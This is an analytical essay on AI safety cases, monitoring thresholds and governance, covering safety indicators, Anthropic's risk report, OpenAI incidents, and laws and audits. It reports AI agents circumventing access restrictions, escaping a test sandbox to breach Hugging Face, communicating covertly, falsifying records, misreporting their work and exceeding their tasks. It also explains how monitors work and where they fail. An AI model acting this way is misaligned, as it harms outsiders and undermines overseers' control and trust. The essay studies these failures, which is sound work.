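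Self-driving cars offer a model for deciding when old evidence stops counting. UL 4600, the safety standard for autonomous products, requires safety performance indicators. Each indicator compares a measurement with a threshold and is attached to a claim. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that if the threshold is breached, the claim is false. Engineers then have to find the cause, update the safety case and, if necessary, slow the cars down, keep them out of certain areas or take the fleet off the road.

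The billing firm could do the same for its claim that the reviewing engineer misses no more than one in twenty of the agent's errors. Each month it would hide 100 faulty changes among the roughly 1,700 she reviews, count how many she approves, and remove those before they go live. If the claim is true, she should approve about five at most.

The firm also has to decide how many approved errors will trigger a response. With a threshold of six, an engineer who really does miss one in twenty will set off a false alarm in about 38 per cent of months. A threshold of ten cuts false alarms to about 3 per cent of months, but the firm will then overlook a doubling of her miss rate about 45 per cent of the time. The firm could use both thresholds. At six, it would plant another 100 errors the following week. At ten, it would withdraw the agent's write access and treat the claim about invoices as unsupported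 until it knows what went wrong.

This is a leading indicator, because it can warn the firm before a customer receives a wrong invoice. Customer complaints are a lagging indicator, and UL 4600 doesn't allow a developer to rely on lagging indicators alone.

The longer a company needs to respond to a problem, the earlier its alarm has to go off. In the misuse case by Clymer and colleagues, the developer may need a month to repair its safeguards, so it can't wait until the risk reaches its limit, *T*. It estimates how far the risk could rise over the next month if the safeguards suddenly stopped working, and keeps that estimate below *T*. The billing firm can revoke its agent's access in a minute, so it can set its alarm threshold much closer to its limit.

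A claim can also be false when no indicator has crossed its threshold. The firm planted only errors that somebody there thought of, and version 4 may make a different kind. Ratiu and colleagues suggest monitoring the indicators themselves, for example by recording every accident that happened without a lower-level alarm first. This reveals a gap in the indicators only after an accident, and they acknowledge that there may be no sufficient set of indicators for a complex system in a changing environment.

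### Anthropic's conditions for reusing an argument

A developer can state in advance what would make its safety argument stop applying. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 warns that its reasoning doesn't automatically extend to similar later models, because small changes in fine-tuning can alter a model's behaviour. It lists "load-bearing" claims that its conclusion depends on and gives examples of what would put each in doubt.

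| Load-bearing claim | What would put it in doubt |
|---|---|
| Every widely used new model has had an alignment audit | Broad use of a newly fine-tuned model, except after a patch that used under 5 per cent of the original fine-tuning compute and that Anthropic has good reason to think made no relevant difference |
| New abilities don't undermine the safeguards around the model | A score above 60 per cent on SHADE-Arena, a test of completing a harmful side task unnoticed |
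| Many people can see how the model behaves | Use in a risky setting where fewer than 25 technical staff have meaningful visibility |
| Progress is gradual | At least five times as many episodes of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as the previous model, or an equivalent jump in pretraining |
| No major government relies heavily on a Claude model for high-stakes decisions | Credible evidence that a government which uses Claude relies on any language model in this way |

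With such a list, outsiders who learn that a new model had six times as much reinforcement learning can ask for a new argument without first proving that the model is dangerous.

The numbers leave gaps, though. The limit on reinforcement learning compares each model with the one before it, so two successive fourfold increases would multiply the training by sixteen without breaching the limit. Another condition partly closes this gap by comparing a new model's reasoning with that of Opus 4.6 itself. Anthropic would also have to decide what counts as "meaningful visibility". The indicators also depend on the quality of the tests behind them, and Anthropic had privately disclosed methodological problems with the SHADE-Arena experiment to METR.

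METR thought the list should also have included the assumption that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale. Another developer might have weaker safeguards, which would give the model more opportunity for sabotage than it has at Anthropic. METR mostly agreed that the risk would be low for later models within the stated scope, but considered the omission a significant issue. If another major developer adopted Claude widely, none of the listed conditions would prompt Anthropic to reconsider that part of its case.

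### When a model stops giving up

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. During limited internal use, it misbehaved in ways that the pre-deployment tests had not captured.

In one case, the model had instructions to post an experiment's results only on the company's internal messaging system. The benchmark's instructions called for posting results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the benchmark and spent about an hour finding a way around the restrictions on outside access. Those restrictions had a good record partly because earlier models had given up when they met them. Ten-minute tests wouldn't have revealed the weakness, no matter how many were run.

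OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the failures it had seen. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks and gave users a better view of the model's work. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, since steps that look acceptable individually can lead to a result nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user.

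OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. One missed action was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out before it took effect. OpenAI restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

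The replays are reasonable evidence that the repairs work on the failures that prompted them. They are much weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet, and several weeks is a short time to look for those.

### Agents that were not isolated

On the day OpenAI published that account, its staff were linking suspicious activity on its systems to a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running cybersecurity tests in an environment meant to keep the agents away from the internet and one another. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company had tested and validated this environment. But the agents found ways to communicate and get out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

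The assumption that the agents were isolated turned out to be false. OpenAI had relied on that assumption when it switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, which is far less dangerous when the agents can't reach anyone. The test scores also depended on isolation, because agents that share their discoveries are not making independent attempts.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. In late May, an internal team noticed improvised messages between agents and forbidden internet access. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test. On-call staff advised that the run could continue. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and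 responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents were communicating again the next day. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to uncover the whole incident.

A dynamic safety case would have linked the June alert to the claim that the agents were isolated. A breach would have removed the support for that claim, and with it the reason for running the tests with fewer safeguards. The tests might still have continued, because staff who can let a run continue could also decide that a threshold doesn't apply.

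OpenAI was not running its monitors of its models' written reasoning on these tests. The company says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI has improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident.

### What six days of investigation could establish

Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. They seemed to be motivated more by learning how the test was scored than by stealing the answers. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed.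 OpenAI's own analysis found that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed came from a group of 198 tasks (out of 898) that none of its models had ever solved.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI, but couldn't query the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

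The records contained far too much text for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse most of it. The model made errors that they didn't notice for some time. The agents had also falsified records in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. All the examples METR found were small and obvious, but a more skilful falsification could have escaped notice.

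METR's account of how the agents cooperated is fairly strong because METR could still compare the transcripts with the messages. But it does not show whether anyone can trust OpenAI's test environment again. The agreed scope covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded the origins of the behaviour in training, the effectiveness of the safeguards, the planned repairs and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation, including a check of whether the planned repairs address the causes, could take weeks or months.

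The incident is also weaker evidence about OpenAI's products than about its tests. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

### How much is a quiet period worth?

An agent left the first message on 12 May, almost ten weeks before the alert on 19 July. Delays like this make a record without incidents weaker evidence, just as sparse monitoring does.

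Suppose the billing agent makes 400 changes a week, complaints take ten weeks to arrive, and customers notice only one faulty change in four. After 26 weeks without a complaint, only the first 6,400 of its 10,400 changes are old enough to count, and they are equivalent to about 1,600 fully checked ones. The formula for clean tests then gives an upper bound of 0.19 per cent on the failure rate, almost twice the firm's limit of 0.1 per cent. Treating all 10,400 changes as faultless would give a bound below 0.03 per cent, which is within the limit. If the developer replaced the agent in week 20, none of the new version's changes is old enough to count.

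Anthropic used the uneventful record of earlier models as evidence about Opus 4.6. It argued that if models such as Opus 4.5 had been pursuing dangerous goals, their wide use would probably have produced warning signs, and that Opus 4.6 was similar enough for some of this reassurance to apply to it too. Anthropic stressed that the argument requires similar training, a predecessor that isn't dramatically less capable, and good information about how people use that predecessor. METR, which had private information about the changes between the two models, thought the changes were plausibly too large for Opus 4.5's behaviour to provide strong assurance about Opus 4.6.

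### Learning from release, and its limits

OpenAI concluded from its long-running model that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. Developers should therefore begin with limited, monitored use and be ready to pause or go back. This approach found failures that the tests had missed. A developer that waited for complete tests before allowing any use might wait forever, because nobody knows how to write a test for a failure they haven't imagined.

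But it works only if the first failures are small, someone notices them, and the damage can be repaired. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results its model had posted on GitHub, but other people had already seen the method. Several later record-breaking entries cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, a competitor's model. This did little harm, but withdrawing the results would have been just as ineffective if the model had published customer records.

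The Hugging Face incident is a harder case for gradual release because it happened during a test. OpenAI never intended to release the model that drove the attack, and the harm fell on a company that had not agreed to take part. Limited release can't protect outsiders from a system that is already dangerous during testing. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". If this personal forecast is right, developers can't count on learning what to fix from a survivable failure.

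A developer should have more evidence before making a change if it can't undo the consequences. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* calls for stronger outside evidence and explicit authorisation before consequential use when changes are harder to reverse. A trial can easily miss a rare disaster, and if it does reveal one, the harm has already happened.

The billing firm could let its agent work on draft invoices, which staff can correct, and widen its access as the record grows. The firm could use a copy of its customer data to test whether the agent deletes any, or withhold permission to delete, but it shouldn't use a live trial to find out. A backup would make a deletion reversible if someone has recently checked that it can be restored.

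## Who decides that testing was sufficient?

Suppose the evidence leaves a 10 per cent chance that the billing agent has a serious flaw, which would cause $50,000 of damage before anyone stopped it. Another month of testing would certainly reveal the flaw, but the delay would cost the firm $3,000. The extra month is worthwhile because it removes an expected loss of $5,000. But if customers bore $40,000 of the damage, the firm's own expected loss would be only $1,000, and it would save money by skipping the test. If a competitor's launch raised the firm's cost of delay to $6,000, it would save money by skipping the test even if it had to pay for all the damage.

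Whether the same evidence is enough depends on whose losses count and the consequences of delay, so somebody has to set the acceptable risk, decide when testing can stop, and say who may refuse a release. For the most capable models, the developer usually does all of this. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), acknowledges that "frontier laboratories largely set their own rules" and wants Congress to change that.

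### How three developers decide

The table compares OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a full assessment | Signs that a model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of dangerous capability | A schedule of three to six months, or a model much more capable than those already assessed | Test scores that reach an alert threshold, set below the dangerous level |
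| Main document | A capabilities report and a safeguards report | A risk report | A safety case |
| Who approves | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal group | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | A corporate governance body |
| Outside review | Evaluators chosen by OpenAI | Reviewers chosen by Anthropic, compulsory only for some reports | At the company's discretion |

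A trigger based on test scores fails if the tests miss the danger. A schedule doesn't depend on the tests, but a model can change a good deal in six months. At all three companies, insiders make the final decision. An outside reviewer may disagree publicly. METR did so with part of an Anthropic risk report, but by then people had been using the model for months.

OpenAI's internal group is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different departments. It reads both reports, judges the remaining risk and recommends whether to release the model. OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. In August 2026 the company said it wanted to revise this framework, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

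A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It covers risks such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion of damage. OpenAI sorts models into tiers of capability for each kind of danger. For cyberattacks, a model reaches the top tier if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI sets in advance the test scores that may indicate a new tier, but the final determination is a "holistic judgment" that also draws on red teaming, expert opinion and the quality of the tests.

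Some judgement is unavoidable, and OpenAI says it has been cautious, treating some models as over a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. It also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what might invalidate that reasoning. However, its rules for accepting risk don't specify the probability at which a disaster that kills 50 people becomes unacceptable, so two honest executives could read the same file and reach opposite decisions while both following the rules.

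The developer also chooses which dangers to assess. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking mass manipulation under its Preparedness Framework. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2025) that it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their systems were approaching them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does cover harmful manipulation, because the European code of practice lists it, but OpenAI still decides what evidence about it is enough. The company calls its approach exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release will often work better than tests beforehand.

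### Reviews before the public release

A review just before launch would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares the break-in to a plane that crashes on a test flight and kills people who were never passengers.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal use and release, and requires a safety review before the model moves to each next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet know how the model behaves. During internal use, employees use the model for practical work, which can involve the wider internet, the company's code and its internal messages, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home. Isolation protects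 less at that stage, so OpenAI needs better evidence that the model behaves as intended.

That is a sensible way to match evidence to risk, but it is less clear who decides at each stage. OpenAI writes that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these determinations, but doesn't specify which ones must go to the group.

OpenAI had already published guidelines for an earlier decision, whether to begin or continue a training run. The guidelines, dated 29 September, cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model, according to The Indian Express. They describe safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because OpenAI doubts it can yet make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power. For now, it recommends measures such as storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them and setting a level of evaluation awareness that would block further progress.

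According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, the guidelines also call for approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Staff should record their dissents in a pre-mortem, an exercise in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain why. Mowshowitz considers the full set of guidelines a good aspiration but not an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would like the board and ordinary technical staff to have vetoes as well, so that the power to stop a run isn't concentrated at one level of management.

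As with overlapping evidence, second and third approvals may add very little if all three approvers rely on the same summary or answer to the same boss. A reorganisation in the summer of 2026 put OpenAI's safety teams under a vice president responsible for both research and safety, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that this would give safety work an earlier and more direct role in launch decisions. It may, but it also makes the same executive responsible for getting models built and for raising objections to them.

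*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI had begun requiring staff to link every research job that runs a model as an agent to an approved safety case. A central service called Control Room authorises each job, and the model produces no output without that authorisation. This is an improvement on a policy document, which a busy researcher could ignore. But OpenAI had called safety cases aspirational only six weeks earlier, so these documents are probably much lighter than a safety case for a reactor. The software can check only that somebody approved a case, not whether its argument is good.

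### Can employees object?

Recording dissent helps only if people are willing to dissent. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Mikita Balesni, lead author of the scheming paper discussed earlier. They published a letter urging the company to protect open discussion of safety. OpenAI replied that they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*.

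Outsiders can't tell from these statements whether the dismissals were fair. Even if they were, an employee who is unsure what she may disclose might keep her doubts to herself, and the pre-mortem will then include fewer objections than staff have. OpenAI could reduce this problem by letting staff send dissents directly to the board committee or an outside evaluator, with exact rules on what they may disclose.

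David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw safety reports for 12 launches before he resigned. He wrote in an essay, described in The Standard's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*, that OpenAI does not take enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to.

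### The model that OpenAI withheld

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model did worse than its predecessor on two kinds of alignment test. It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it more often went beyond its task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

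This is good evidence that alignment tests can stop a release at OpenAI. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* notes that Anthropic launched a new model the same day, so OpenAI held back despite visible competition. By contrast, none of the six early red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined led a company to withhold its model.

The decision is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if caution were expensive. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so customers already had a strong model, and OpenAI could reuse the base model for later versions. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users. An agent that misreports its work is unsafe and annoying, so commercial and safety reasons both favored the decision. A harder test would be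 a model that customers love but that has a small chance of helping someone build a weapon.

Jain also said that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a "trade-off". If the standard for release depends on such a trade-off, outsiders need to know what OpenAI weighed against safety. A published rule might specify, for example, how large a fall in honesty scores would block a release, whatever the model's other merits.

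### Publishing, testing, being audited, asking permission

Laws can reduce developers' control over these decisions to very different degrees. A duty to publish lets other people criticise a decision. A duty to test ensures that some evidence exists, and a duty to be audited brings in someone who can check it. Only a duty to obtain approval lets someone else decide before release.

| Measure | Publish? | Test? | Outside examination? | Approval before release? |
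|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A summary, where needed | Yes | Yes, with exceptions | No |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | As the developer's own framework provides | No, but the developer must disclose any | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | As the developer's own framework provides | No | No |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | No duty for developers | No | Voluntary | No |
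| White House Accord | No | Internal monitoring, as a promise | A promise | No |

The European Union comes closest to demanding a proper argument. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to reduce serious risks. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Those who sign it give the EU's AI Office a report justifying why the model's remaining risks are acceptable, normally by the time the model goes on sale. They also have independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar enough to one already shown to be safe or a proper search finds no suitable evaluator. Developers don't need the AI Office's consent to release a model, but the office can later demand changes or a recall.

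The exception for developers who search for a qualified evaluator and don't find one is practical, since there are so few. But it also lets developers release a system without an evaluator because of a shortage that their own secrecy rules may worsen.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, and the law protects whistleblowers. A developer that makes a false statement or fails to follow its framework can be fined up to $1 million. The law thus enforces rules that each company writes for itself. This helps when a company promises a test and then drops it, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

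New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. It adds a state office to oversee developers and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Lehane hopes states will converge on common safeguards that Congress can then adopt, which he calls "reverse federalism".

### Who may call themselves an auditor?

California's governor signed two more laws on 9 September 2026, but neither requires AI developers to have their work independently assessed. Headlines about the laws can mislead on this point. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, as saying that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework".

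SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that nobody has to hire one to develop or deploy an AI system. Auditors may accept market-rate payment from the companies they assess, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also have procedures for suspending auditors who misrepresent their work or have conflicts of interest.

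AB 1405 applies to all auditors who check AI systems for compliance with California law, not only those with the state's designation. They must register from 2029. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that they may not audit their own earlier work and must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who held material responsibility for the same subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months. An executive order of 18 September brought some deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing designated auditors inside frontier AI companies.

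These are reasonable foundations, since a duty to be audited does little good if anyone can call themselves an auditor. But the laws define an audit as an examination of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. For a frontier developer, much of that law is SB 53, which requires it to follow its own framework. An auditor could therefore confirm that the developer had followed every step of a framework that allows too much risk.

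SB 1119, signed the next day, does require operators of companion chatbots to have independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. California will therefore require these audits before it requires any audit of whether a frontier model could help to cause a catastrophe.

### Could Washington say no?

As of early December 2026, Congress had three major AI proposals before it and had passed none, as Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

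Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to begin.

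The difference between blocking and approving matters most when the evidence is unclear. If an overworked regulator hasn't finished reading the file, the model can be released when officials only have the power to block it, but stays off the market when the developer needs approval. Requiring approval is therefore safer when a mistake would be irreversible, but it can also hold back useful models, and it would work badly if the officials lacked the expertise to judge a safety case.

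The White House has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers: controls on the model, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. Trump called the accord morally binding. It has no legal force, and the leaders of Microsoft and several other companies attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

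The accord leaves out most of what would make the third layer comparable between companies. It names no common auditor and no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The outside auditor's task is to assess whether the controls work as intended. If a company intends its filter to stop nine out of ten attacks, and it does, the auditor can give a favourable report without considering whether letting the tenth through is acceptable.

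### A standards body run by the industry

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to fill some of these gaps with a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA, which they hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. According to Li Jia of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, who drew on a report in The Information, SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, spell out how developers should carry out their voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. The founders hadn't decided whether it would test models itself or how it would divide that work with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

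In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an AI body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. He argued that the industry should provide most of the money because large-scale testing needs expensive computers and staff (quoted in The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). His argument has some force, since a regulator that can't afford to run the models can't check much.

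But brokers who deal with the American public generally have to join FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules. The three companies would launch SAFA without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A developer that disliked a SAFA standard could presumably leave, or never join. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has already rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should answer for its own products, as ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports.

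Other critics fear that SAFA would be too powerful. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to his largest competitors writing them. If a standard required, say, $20 million of testing, Google could easily afford it, but the expense could exclude a small company, even if nobody intended that. Li reports similar worries about developers of open models, who might have to meet standards they had no part in writing.

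Compulsory membership would answer the first objection but make the second worse, unless small developers and outsiders had seats on the body or the rules applied only to models above some level of capability. Government approval of SAFA's standards would help with both. Lehane himself says that industry standards should complement mandatory federal rules, not replace them.

### What does the decision-maker stand to lose?

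Competition makes delays more damaging, as it did for the billing firm. In 2025 OpenAI faced reports that it had greatly shortened its safety reviews, and its head of preparedness replied that automation had helped it find "a good balance", according to The Decoder. Faster tests aren't necessarily worse, but when the launch date is fixed, testing stops when time runs out, and the evidence then depends on the schedule as much as on the risk.

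In its 2025 update to the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to remain more protective than the rival. There is a case for this, since a cautious company that loses all its customers can't protect anyone. But if every developer adopted the same clause, one careless release could lead them all to relax their requirements.

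Liability counters this pressure by making the developer pay for harm to others. In the billing example, if customers could recover their $40,000 and the delay cost $3,000, the firm would run the extra test. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop the company from deploying new models without outside safety checks.

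Lawsuits deter best when the company could afford to pay for the harm. A company worth $1 trillion loses no more from a $10 trillion disaster than from a $1 trillion one, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes. Liability may also discourage frank records. An engineer's written objection helps a safety committee, but a plaintiff could later use it as evidence, so a cautious lawyer might advise her to raise it by phone instead.

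SB 813 gives developers a legal reason to hire auditors. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Because an audit might save a developer millions in court, the developer also has good reason to look for an auditor who will find little wrong.

Developers still choose who examines them. OpenAI selected Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for its first embedded assessments. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz calls these evaluators credible but thinks the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. Apollo, for instance, can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo is allowed to disclose the refusal.

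A ban on fees that depend on the result, like California's, doesn't stop a developer from shopping for a lenient auditor. Suppose one qualified auditor in five would accept a weak safety case. A developer with a weak case has a 20 per cent chance of passing if a regulator assigns the auditor at random. If the developer can sound out five auditors before hiring one, the chance that at least one is lenient is about 67 per cent, and the public will see only the report from the auditor it hired.
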